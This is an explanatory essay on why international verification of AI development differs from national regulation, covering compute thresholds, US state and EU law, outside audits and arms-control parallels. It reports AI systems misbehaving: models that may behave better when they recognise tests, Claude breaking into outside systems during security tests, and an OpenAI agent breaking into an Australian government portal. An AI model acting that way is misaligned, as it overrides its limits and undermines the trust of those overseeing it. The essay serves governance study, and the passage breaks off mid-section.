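# International monitoring and verification of AI development, and why it needs its own review process

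## AI development and how national regulators review it

International verification of AI development means checking whether states that have agreed to limit or oversee advanced AI are keeping the agreement. As of December 2026, no agreement between states provides for such checks, and most of the designs for them have not been put into practice. Interest in verification comes from a problem familiar from arms control, where a government may want a deal but reject it because it could not tell whether the other side was cheating. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both gain by cooperating but fail to because neither can rely on the other.

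National regulation is further along than international verification. California's law on the most advanced AI is in force, similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027, and the European Union has imposed duties on developers since August 2025. Outside evaluators have also begun to examine AI companies' safety claims. All of this relies on courts and fines that companies must answer to, and a state reviewing another state mostly lacks such means. Even so, most practical experience of reviewing AI development comes from these national efforts.

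### How developers build and run a model

Most of the systems at issue are large language models, the technology behind chatbots and the AI agents that write software. Each model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that combines them with an input to produce an output. Training software, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It feeds the model a passage of text, has it predict the next token (a word or part of one), and then adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens.

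Developers need data, algorithms and compute to build an AI model. The data are text, code and images, and increasingly material generated by other models. Algorithms are the design of the model and of the training procedure. Researchers keep improving them, so a given amount of hardware yields a better model than it did a year earlier. Compute is the computing hardware, or the amount of calculation, that goes into training or running AI. It comes from specialised chips that do a very large number of multiplications at once, such as the H100, which the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. A large AI data centre holds tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips, connected by fast cables so that they can work on one model together, along with the power supply and cooling they need.

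The first stage, pretraining, runs on a large cluster of chips for weeks or months. In the next stage, fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on smaller, selected sets of examples so that it follows instructions or refuses dangerous requests. Much of fine-tuning is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as programming problems and the software strengthens whatever led to success. Fine-tuning used to need little computation compared with pretraining, but reinforcement learning has changed that, and a rule that counted only pretraining would miss a fair share of the computation.

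Inference means running a trained model. Producing one answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training, but a popular service answers day and night, and an agent working through a long task uses far more computation than a chatbot does. The same chips can do both training and inference, so their presence in a building does not show which one it is used for. Developers also run new models internally for research and programming before releasing them, and some are never released. A rule that applies only at release does not cover this internal use.

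Training an AI model produces a file of weights. Anyone who obtains a copy can run the model on far fewer chips than training required.

### Why regulators count compute

One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and the usual measure of a training run is the total number it takes. A rough formula gives that number. For each token, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working back through the model to find out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. So the total comes to roughly six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1, a model from 2024 for which the company published both figures, has 405 billion weights and went through about 15.6 trillion tokens of training text:

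6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is nearly four times the threshold in the EU's AI Act, 10²⁵ FLOP, and well short of the 10²⁶ in California's law. (The formula fits models that use all their weights on every token. Many newer ones use only a part, and for those the relevant number is the weights in use.)

Nvidia's H100 chip can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training, and a large run might get 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, 100,000 H100s would need about 29 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Since developers use many kinds of chip, analysts express computing capacity in H100-equivalents. The later B200 counts as a little over two. The conversion is approximate, because chips also differ in memory and in how fast they exchange data, but it lets regulators compare data centres. An American executive order of 2023, which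 President Trump revoked in January 2025, called for reports on clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Regulators focus on compute because the other two inputs to AI development, data and algorithms, are hard to track. Data sets can be copied perfectly and carried on drives, and algorithms can spread through published papers or engineers who remember them. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) names three properties that set compute apart: large training runs need physical sites that draw a lot of power, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and FLOP can be counted. Harack and colleagues similarly argue that compute is easier to put verifiable controls on because it is a physical asset.

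Compute is only a proxy for danger, and it becomes less reliable over time. Ansari cites an estimate that the training compute of frontier systems, the most capable of their time, has doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models, while better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with fewer operations, possibly below the threshold. Domestic regulators can tolerate some of this because they mostly use the threshold to decide who has to file paperwork, but several proposed international agreements would base a prohibition on it.

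The terms that describe the work of regulators and treaty partners overlap in ordinary use, so this section defines three of them. Monitoring is the continuing collection of information about AI activity, whether or not an agreement exists. Verification is any process by which the parties to an agreement assess whether another party is complying. Enforcement constrains or penalises those who do not comply. For example, a utility that records a data centre's electricity meter readings is monitoring. A treaty partner that compares those readings with the host government's declarations, to judge whether that government is complying, is verifying. An order to switch off the data centre's chips is enforcement.

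### A national review, from legal duty to appeal

Regulatory review starts with a law that sets out which developers have which duties. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including fine-tuning, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers determine for themselves whether they meet these thresholds. Ansari finds the same weakness in the EU, American and British arrangements, which all rely on compute figures reported by companies and have no independent technical means of verifying those figures or detecting undisclosed training runs.

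A large developer in California must publish a safety framework that sets out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, the framework has to cover areas such as alignment with national and international standards, internal governance, the security of unreleased model weights and incident response, and the developer has to review it every year. Before releasing a new frontier model, the developer also publishes a transparency report on the model's abilities, intended uses and risk assessments.

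California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act sets no particular standard for developers' disclosures, according to an analysis for the State Assembly. A developer must explain, in a manner it chooses, whether and how it manages catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A large developer violates the statute if it breaks its own framework, so the state can hold it to that framework, but the developer writes the framework itself. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague alignment.

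Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a voluntary safety policy and a supplementary "frontier compliance framework". In October 2026, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin objected that the framework is weaker than the policy and contains nothing binding about models the company uses internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts the exchange, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin has described the document correctly, Anthropic could comply with it fully and a reviewer would still learn little about internal use. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

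California's SB 53 requires developers to report any "critical safety incident", which the law firm ZwillGen summarises as model behaviour that causes, or materially risks, death, serious injury or loss of control over the system. Developers must report to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the law firm Wiley says this deadline differs markedly from California's, although the act otherwise moved closer to California's law. Wiley also notes that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will be able to write rules.

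California's reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that does not look hard for incidents has more time than one that does. The law addresses this by protecting whistleblowers. A frontier developer may not stop covered employees from disclosing a danger to public health or safety, or a breach of the act. According to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, incident reports, internal-use assessments and whistleblowers' reports are all exempt from the state's public records law. Officials may share them with other parts of government after considering trade secrets and security.

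Everything in the file so far comes from the company or its staff, but an audit adds an outside assessment. SB 53 requires developers to describe their use of outside assessors but doesn't require them to hire any. Illinois went further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, so nobody yet knows how thorough they will be or what evidence auditors will accept.

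When a developer breaks the law in California, the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's act, in effect from 1 January 2027, sets the same maximum for a first violation, and its main duties likewise fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). A $1 million fine is less than 0.2 per cent of such a company's annual revenue, so publicity and the prospect of further suits probably matter more to it. Because California must seek the penalty through a civil action, the company can contest the facts and the law before a judge and then appeal.

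The EU's AI Act gives the regulator more power. Every provider of a general-purpose model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks, must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, maintain a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk. Its provider must also notify the European Commission, test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

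These duties took effect in August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, and models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw one. It can also fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. These powers are closer to inspection than anything in the American state laws, although the Commission too will usually depend on the provider for the model and the records.

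### What METR could establish about Anthropic

Anthropic's voluntary report on the catastrophic risks of its own models, published in August 2026, shows how much a reviewer can learn when a company cooperates. The report is 186 pages long, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an explanatory post on the forum LessWrong. It covers chemical and biological weapons, AI that automates AI research, and misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

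Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and very unlikely to have severe misalignment across all their behaviour without the company knowing. Anthropic also argues that its safeguards would probably mitigate the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. The company lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere, which would make good test results weaker evidence than they seem.

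METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review relatively lightweight and say they worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers adjusted some wording and methodology after Anthropic's comments but changed none of their conclusions.

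The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk as of July 2026 was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also read examples missing from the public version, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

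Outside review of a company's report is useful. Readers with the right expertise followed a long technical argument, identified which parts supported the conclusion, and trusted that conclusion for a different reason from the one the company stressed. A review can also lead a company to change its text. In May, METR (2026) judged that a section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, then published a second version of the review to account for the changes it expected Anthropic to make. Reviewers who work only from a company's own report can find gaps in its reasoning, but they cannot find records that the company left out or didn't know it had.

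A developer can overlook records without meaning to hide them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July. In August, while assembling files for METR, an outside reviewer, staff found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, including one that showed a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious. Preparing for outside review led staff to the fourth incident, but the company still did the searching itself, and a reporting deadline could not have helped during the seven months when nobody knew there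 was anything to report.

The obvious remedy is wider access, which Anthropic has begun to grant. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. It said evaluators need both expertise and independence, which rules out holding shares in the company. The first results came on 5 November in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data. The review again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but added that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research at the time.

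The public cannot retrace most of the reasoning behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic let the evaluators share their highest-level conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know where evidence is missing but have to trust METR about what it shows.

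Even with full access, reviewers would still have to work out what to test for. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" as though the science were more mature than it is. Financial auditors check accounts against settled rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Companies seldom make claims that evidence could clearly confirm or refute, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that training taught the model to do well on that benchmark. The November assessment supports Cotra's warning. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's, who looked at the same material, were both significantly uncertain about it.

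## Why reviewing a state differs from regulating a company

METR saw what Anthropic agreed to show it. If Anthropic had refused, a government could still have demanded much of the same material by law, as it could in any national review. An international agreement would put the government itself under review. The argument that this calls for a different process has five premises.

1. The reviewed party is the government that would otherwise compel disclosure, and it may itself be the violator.
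2. No authority stands above it, so reviewers get access only with its consent, which it can withdraw.
3. The reviewer is a rival state, or a body that answers to rivals.
4. The state has to show that nothing undeclared exists, as well as that everything it declared is in order.
5. A breach may shift power between states before any penalty takes effect.

If these premises hold, every stage of a review changes. There is no such review of AI to draw on yet, so the right-hand column below describes what the premises imply, with arms control as a guide.

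| | A national regulator reviews a company | States review a state |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The law compels it, and a court can enforce the demand | The state consents to it by treaty, and can later delay it, narrow it or end it |
| Evidence | Company records, with penalties for false statements | Declarations that the government may have falsified, so reviewers also need physical evidence they can check themselves |
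| Confidentiality | The regulator holds trade secrets under domestic law | Inspectors might pass secrets to a rival, so the rules limit what they can learn in the first place |
| Decision | The regulator decides, and the company can appeal to a court | Other states or a joint body decide, and the accused state may reject the finding |
| Remedy | Fines, orders to stop, removal from the market | Diplomatic pressure, sanctions, or the other parties' own withdrawal from the agreement |

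The distinction between reviewing a state and regulating a company is easily confused with the distinction between regulating AI use and regulating AI development. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) separates the use of AI within a country, for example in hiring or medical diagnosis, from the development of more capable systems at the global frontier. Governments already regulate use. Development goes on in dozens of countries with published methods, and Koonin concludes that domestic oversight can make a country's companies more accountable but cannot constrain development worldwide.

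National regulators also review AI development. California's law, for example, covers training and internal use by the developers within its reach, and a training run is much the same activity in California as in Shanghai. Reviewing a state is different because a company answers to a government, whereas a government is mostly not accountable to anyone outside its borders.

### How well the premises hold

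Some of these differences are of degree, because a national regulator would face the same problem with a company that was rich, secretive or dishonest enough. Others are differences in kind, because no company could create them.

A government differs in kind from a company because it writes the laws it has to obey, issues the search warrants and commands the police who carry them out. Its laws are therefore weak evidence about its own conduct. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can show others its legal code and even its record of enforcement, but it would have great difficulty showing that it was not secretly acting against both.

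A state is rarely a single actor. *A Narrow Path*, a treaty proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, relies on national regulators that are independent of political decisions and can halt training runs, revoke licences and even dissolve companies. Chinese regulators cannot have that kind of independence, because they work within a system led by the Communist Party. Local officials can also obstruct inspections. During the air pollution campaign of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors, until Beijing sent in its own inspection teams. A province that regards an AI developer as its champion would have similar reasons to control what inspectors see. The central government would then not be the violator, and might want the truth as much as a treaty partner does.

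China's civil nuclear industry is a more hopeful comparison. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, works there alongside two Chinese bodies that sit within Party-led ministries. These bodies are useful for their technical competence and for records that outsiders can check, and hardly at all for their independence. The comparison is a mild test, because China is a recognised nuclear-weapon state and chooses which sites to offer for inspection. Still, a treaty that depended on independent regulators would be fragile anywhere, because any government with a secret programme could tell its regulator to leave that programme alone.

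The UN Security Council is a partial exception to the claim that no authority stands above a state. It can bind states, and it imposed weapons inspections on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. But the United States and China, home to the leading AI developers, each hold a veto there. Even in Iraq, according to Harack and colleagues, Saddam Hussein kept obstructing the inspectors because they might expose his regime's security apparatus to foreign powers that could use the information to attack it. States can also leave treaties, and in 2003 North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Harack and colleagues argue that any verification scheme must assume that a host state might seize a site by force, however unlikely that seems.

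A state can use satellites and spies to learn something about another state's AI development without that state's consent. Harack and colleagues expect these methods to show, in broad terms, the other state's investment in computing and power supply, but they do not think the methods can reliably show what the computers are doing.

Companies can also escape national regulation to some extent. Koonin explains that bank supervision works because banks need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, whereas an AI developer that found supervision intolerable could relocate, spread out its operations or publish its model. But a company that relocates comes under another government, while a state that leaves a treaty has no higher authority over it. This legal difference is one of kind, but the treaty's other parties can reduce its practical effect by withholding things the state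 wants, such as chips or trade.

Rivalry can complicate reviews of both companies and states, but it is a bigger problem with states. Companies fear that secrets will reach competitors, which is why Anthropic redacted so much of METR's evidence. METR, however, has no model of its own to improve with those secrets. A rival state has its own AI programme and military, and an international body has staff and members from such states. A rival may also have reasons to make a false accusation, or to keep quiet about a real breach because it wants something else from the violator.

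Under many agreements between states, each party is both prover and verifier, so a state that abuses its inspection rights can expect the same treatment when it is inspected. Regulation lacks this deterrent because companies do not inspect their regulators.

The duty to show that nothing undeclared exists is also harder to meet for a state than for a company, though the difference is one of degree. Suppose a state owns a million H100-equivalents and inspectors can fully account for 98 per cent of them. The other 20,000, running at 40 per cent of peak speed, would complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 145 days. A national regulator has the same problem with a company's chips, but it can demand the chip seller's invoices and the electricity company's records, and question employees under oath.

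Koonin is more pessimistic, writing that training a model with 70 billion weights on a rented cluster would look from outside just like weather forecasting. But such a model is fairly small. Training it on 15 trillion tokens of text would take about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the thresholds in both the EU's and California's laws. Frontier training runs need far more chips and power, and are harder to hide.

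That leaves the effect of a breach on the balance of power. A company that considers breaking a rule can compare its gain, G, with the penalty, F, multiplied by the probability of detection, q. Compliance pays if

q × F > G

A legislature can raise the penalty F, and a company that profits from a violation can still be made to pay it in full. When a state breaches an agreement, the other parties have to impose the penalty, and a successful breach may leave them less able to do so. In that case, F falls as the gain G rises, and once F is smaller than G, even certain detection (q = 1) does not deter a breach. Harack and colleagues make a related point with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation lasts only if each player can detect the other's defection and is likely to punish it in later rounds.

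How far this applies depends on what the agreement forbids. Harack and colleagues note that the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. A late incident report would not upset the balance of power either, but a secret training run that produced a much stronger military AI might. Koonin expects states to be more tempted to defect as AI becomes more decisive in war. The difference between states and companies is again one of degree, since a company could in principle also become too powerful for its government to punish.

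The main reasons for a separate process are that a state controls its own investigators and that no authority stands above it. How demanding the process has to be depends on rivalry, hidden facilities and shifts of power.

### Shared tools and stronger audits

One objection is that reviewing a state would require the same tools as regulating a company. Scher and Thiergart accept in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that many of the mechanisms they survey would also serve domestic regulation. Counting chips is the same work whoever orders it, and a country that develops the tools for its own use would have a head start on verifying a treaty.

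Scher and Thiergart assume that governments are heavily involved in AI development and that well-resourced states are trying to evade the checks. A tool that works on a cooperative company may fail under those conditions. Ansari describes software that identifies AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from data such as power use and network traffic, but that result comes from cooperative cloud environments, and nobody has systematically tested the method on operators who disguise their work. Nvidia's H100 chip also has built-in counters that record how many operations it performs. Ansari thinks regulators could adapt them for cooperative domestic providers but considers them the weakest option against an adversary, because Nvidia designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering.

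Reviewers also have to look in different places when a state is adversarial. Without restrictions, developers tend to put a large training run in a few large data centres. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state secretly breaking a ban would spread the run over many smaller sites, so inspectors might have to monitor centres with only a few thousand chips. They also conclude that verification needs some participation from the monitored country. A treaty has to give the state reasons to participate, because no regulator can compel a state the way it can compel a company.

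Another objection is that audits form a continuum, with arms control at one end. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines four "AI Assurance Levels" that differ in how much the auditors take on trust. For limited assurance, a small team typically spends a few weeks testing a model and reading documents, and takes the company's statements largely at face value. The team can find obvious gaps but not deliberate concealment. For moderate assurance, auditors spend months repeating a sample of the company's own tests and examining records of how it allocated its compute. They can catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but they still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, and they would miss an undisclosed training run.

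High assurance requires years of continuous access to all the company's models, its compute records and its major decisions as it makes them. Auditors should then notice any major undisclosed run, unless someone has compromised the monitoring equipment or several parties are colluding. Very high assurance is meant to hold against a well-funded opponent that cheats wherever it can. At this level, several independent teams make unannounced inspections, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers who reveal unaccounted-for compute.

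Brundage and colleagues designed this top level to connect auditing with arms control. They suggest that checking cooperation between the United States and China may eventually require it, and that advances in AI could make it necessary within a single country too. In January 2026 they judged high assurance at least very difficult and very high assurance infeasible, but thought very high assurance might be ready by late 2027 if large investments began soon. They roughly estimate costs of $300,000 for the simplest audit and up to several million dollars a year for either of the top two levels.

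The continuum supports the view that most of the premises describe differences of degree. A sufficiently dishonest company would need the same scrutiny as a state. But the levels measure how much deception an audit can withstand and don't specify where the auditors get their authority. Brundage and colleagues think very high assurance would probably require a government's involvement for legitimacy, enforcement and access to national security information. If that government is the suspect, better auditing methods cannot replace its help. Another state would have to pressure it, and it would have to let the auditors in.

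National regulators have weaknesses too. Industry can capture them, and some governments own the companies they regulate. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which are the ones a treaty partner would worry about most. In these cases domestic review starts to resemble international review, because the government has an interest in the outcome or has agreed not to examine the systems. Domestic review tends to be weakest where the state is in effect reviewing itself, as the argument implies.

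A national regulator can also be a foreign verifier's ally. It knows the industry, can compel records that inspectors cannot, and may be just as keen to catch a company that hides a training run. Harack and colleagues call a review that works through national bodies indirect verification. They expect reviewed states to prefer it because it helps protect their secrets, and other states to prefer direct inspection because it provides more reliable information. The regulator remains an ally only while its government wants breaches found. A verifier has to compare at least some of the regulator's work with evidence the government does not control, so that it can notice if this changes.

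### Four cases

In regulatory cooperation, regulators in different countries share information and help enforce each other's laws, assuming that they all want the truth. Treaty verification has to work without that assumption. Three hypothetical cases and one real one show where each approach is needed.

Suppose a company hides a large training run from its own government by splitting it among several cloud providers. Ansari notes that each provider's records cover only its own customers, so none would see the whole run. The government could still require records from all of them, question staff and prosecute. Foreign regulators could help with records from data centres on their territory, and in this case such cooperation is enough. A treaty partner would mainly want to know whether the government looked for the run and acted on what it found.

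If the government itself ordered the training run, the national regulator may know nothing about it, may lack the security clearance to ask, or may have instructions to certify that all is well. Only treaty verification can deal with this case. But a satellite would show the same unexplained data centre drawing a lot of power whether the company or the government was responsible, so a verifier would usually have to ask the government for an explanation before knowing which it was. A government that had no part in the run has good reason to open the site and punish the company. Stalling would therefore be evidence of the government's involvement, but not proof, because an innocent government may also stall to protect an unrelated secret.

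A foreign-owned data centre in a third country divides authority between governments. The host can enter the building and cut off the power. The owner's government can regulate the company and may have set conditions on the chips' export. Ansari points out that export controls assume governments can check how buyers use chips after the sale and detect diversion through third countries, but the controls provide no way to do either. If both governments want to know how the chips are used, their regulators can share customer and usage records.

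Treaty verification becomes necessary if the owner's government is using the site to escape a limit at home. The host state could then help the verifier a great deal, since it has physical access and may not share the violator's motives. But it could also be profiting from the arrangement, or may never have joined the agreement. A treaty would have to settle which state's total the chips count towards. If both states had to declare them, a reviewer could at least compare the declarations.

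The real case began in June 2026, when OpenAI set an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents released by the Australian government. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal of Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The government found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

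OpenAI took 54 days to discover the break-in of 18 June and another 30 to tell the government, according to Stone (2026) in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*. The company found the break-in while searching back through billions of training and evaluation runs. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that it waited to tell the government because it wanted to investigate and give a full account. Its email then went to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff opened it about 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office.

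A deadline of 15 days from discovery, like California's, would have brought the warning about two weeks sooner, and a proper contact in the government would have saved several more days. Neither would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed.

This case called for regulatory cooperation, not treaty verification. A private company found the break-in and reported it, though late. A foreign intelligence service whose agent had broken in would probably not have reported it. Australia could not search OpenAI's offices in California, but it had some influence over the company because OpenAI does business with Australians. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and offered to help work out how developers and governments should disclose such incidents. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then apologised to members of parliament in person.

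Australia plans to create an AI safety regulator and to require AI companies to report hacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*). Such a law works best on companies with business or assets to lose in Australia. For other companies, Australia would need foreign regulators to share what they learn.

In the aftermath, the government also reviewed itself. The Prime Minister's department ran a rapid review with several agencies, including Services Australia, whose inbox had held the unread warning. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the government accepted and published all 18 recommendations but did not release the findings. Many details of the delay inside the government came out only in November, when the responsible minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at the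 request of a senator, Fatima Payman. A foreign government, with no seat in parliament, could not have requested them this way.

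## What makes an international commitment checkable

A foreign verifier relies on the evidence a state's conduct leaves behind, because it cannot request emails the way an Australian senator can. The amount of evidence depends largely on what the state promised.

A commitment is verifiable in theory if keeping it or breaking it leaves evidence that could reach the verifier. A promise not to train a very large model is verifiable in theory because the training takes thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and several weeks, and produces log files and a set of weights. A promise not to intend a surprise attack is not, because a government can change its mind without leaving anything to inspect. A commitment is verifiable in practice if the verifier can get the evidence in time and tell from it whether the state complied, on terms the state accepts. Harack and colleagues treat verifiability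 as a matter of degree, defined by how well states can determine whether others are complying.

States can always make a commitment checkable by leaving out whatever they cannot check, but what they leave out may be what mattered most. The nuclear test ban of 1963 is an example. An underground explosion sends out seismic waves, so a ban on underground tests was verifiable in theory. In practice, telling a small test from an earthquake required intrusive checks, and the negotiators could not agree on a comprehensive ban. Their treaty covered only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and underground testing continued for decades. An article on the security policy site War on the Rocks recommends the episode as a case study for anyone designing verifiable limits on advanced AI.

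### Five families of agreement

Harack and colleagues sort possible AI agreements into five families and judge how verifiable an example of each would be, now and after five years of serious effort. They give two examples for regulation and rate their verifiability very differently.

| Family | Example | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
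| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Pool resources | Combining resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting and responding to emergencies on computer systems | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Rules for computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

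Transfers are politically limited because the sending state must accept the risk of misuse. A government can check that its chips arrived, but it is harder to be sure that the recipient will never use them against it, and better technology would help only a little. Pooling is easier because states usually do it through a shared institution, which tends to give members enough information to track their contributions. Harack and colleagues cite the European Coal and Steel Community as a precedent that touched on core interests such as security and prosperity.

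Emergency plans and regulation are harder to check because they require credible claims about what computers are doing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the research group behind the study, points out that an inspector standing next to a computer without special tools can learn almost nothing about what it is calculating. Such tools exist on a limited scale for computations that are not very sensitive. For the most sensitive ones, states would first have to invest heavily in secure data centres and verification equipment.

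The study reaches these conclusions under four pessimistic assumptions. The first is that developers will be able to train large models across many distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, so small sites matter as well as large ones. The second is that algorithms may improve quickly, which would increase what a given amount of compute can do. The third is that intelligence agencies and armed forces will use AI secretly. The fourth is that future treaties may need detailed rules even for those secret uses, so verification has to be compatible with secrecy.

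These assumptions make each "yes" more robust, since a scheme that works under them should also work in easier conditions. But they concern only the difficulty of the task. The last column also assumes five years of serious effort, and a government that doubts an agreement will ever come has little reason to fund it. The "yes" for data centres is therefore a judgement about what engineers could build, and is little evidence that states will ask them to build it.

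### From a goal to a claim

Governments usually state what they want from AI as goals, such as safety or human control, which nobody can inspect. On 24 November 2026, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how governance goals can become concrete, checkable claims. They caution that verification mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will take further research, testing and talks with authorities and industry.

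Suppose the goal is that states develop frontier AI carefully. One checkable claim would be that no training run at the listed data centres used more than 10²⁵ FLOP between 1 January and 30 June. This claim specifies the sites, the period and the quantity, so a single authentic log could prove it false. It is also much narrower than the goal, because it leaves out unlisted sites and would allow a careless run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Turning a goal into a checkable claim always loses part of the goal, so negotiators have to ask whether a state could keep to the claim and still do what the other side fears.

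Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary ways to verify claims: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Methods that other writers describe fit these names fairly well.

Oversight relies on people and institutions, such as auditors and inspectors. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the EU, the United States and China already have laws or initiatives under which oversight bodies audit AI safety. These laws and initiatives also depend on developers' own reports, which do not replace outside verification, according to the brief.

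Proof relies on records that a verifier can test mathematically. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong describes tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what actions it took. Cryptography can also prove to an outsider that something happened, without revealing the model's weights or data.

Infrastructure means the chips and buildings themselves. The UN brief mentions hardware that could attest to what developers and operators did with it.

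For the claim about 10²⁵ FLOP, an inspector could read the logs and interview staff. The state could hand over a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes the records without revealing them, and later prove that the recorded steps produce the finished model. Devices in the building could also measure how heavily the chips were used. But staff can lie under orders, a proof covers only the records that the state supplied, and a device covers only the building it is in. A good reason to combine the methods is that a state that wanted to cheat at a listed site would have to defeat all three.

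### What the United States and China have said

American and Chinese diplomacy on AI in 2026 has produced goals but hardly any claims that can be checked. After the two presidents met in Beijing in May, China announced an AI dialogue as a formal outcome, but Washington at first issued no parallel statement, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

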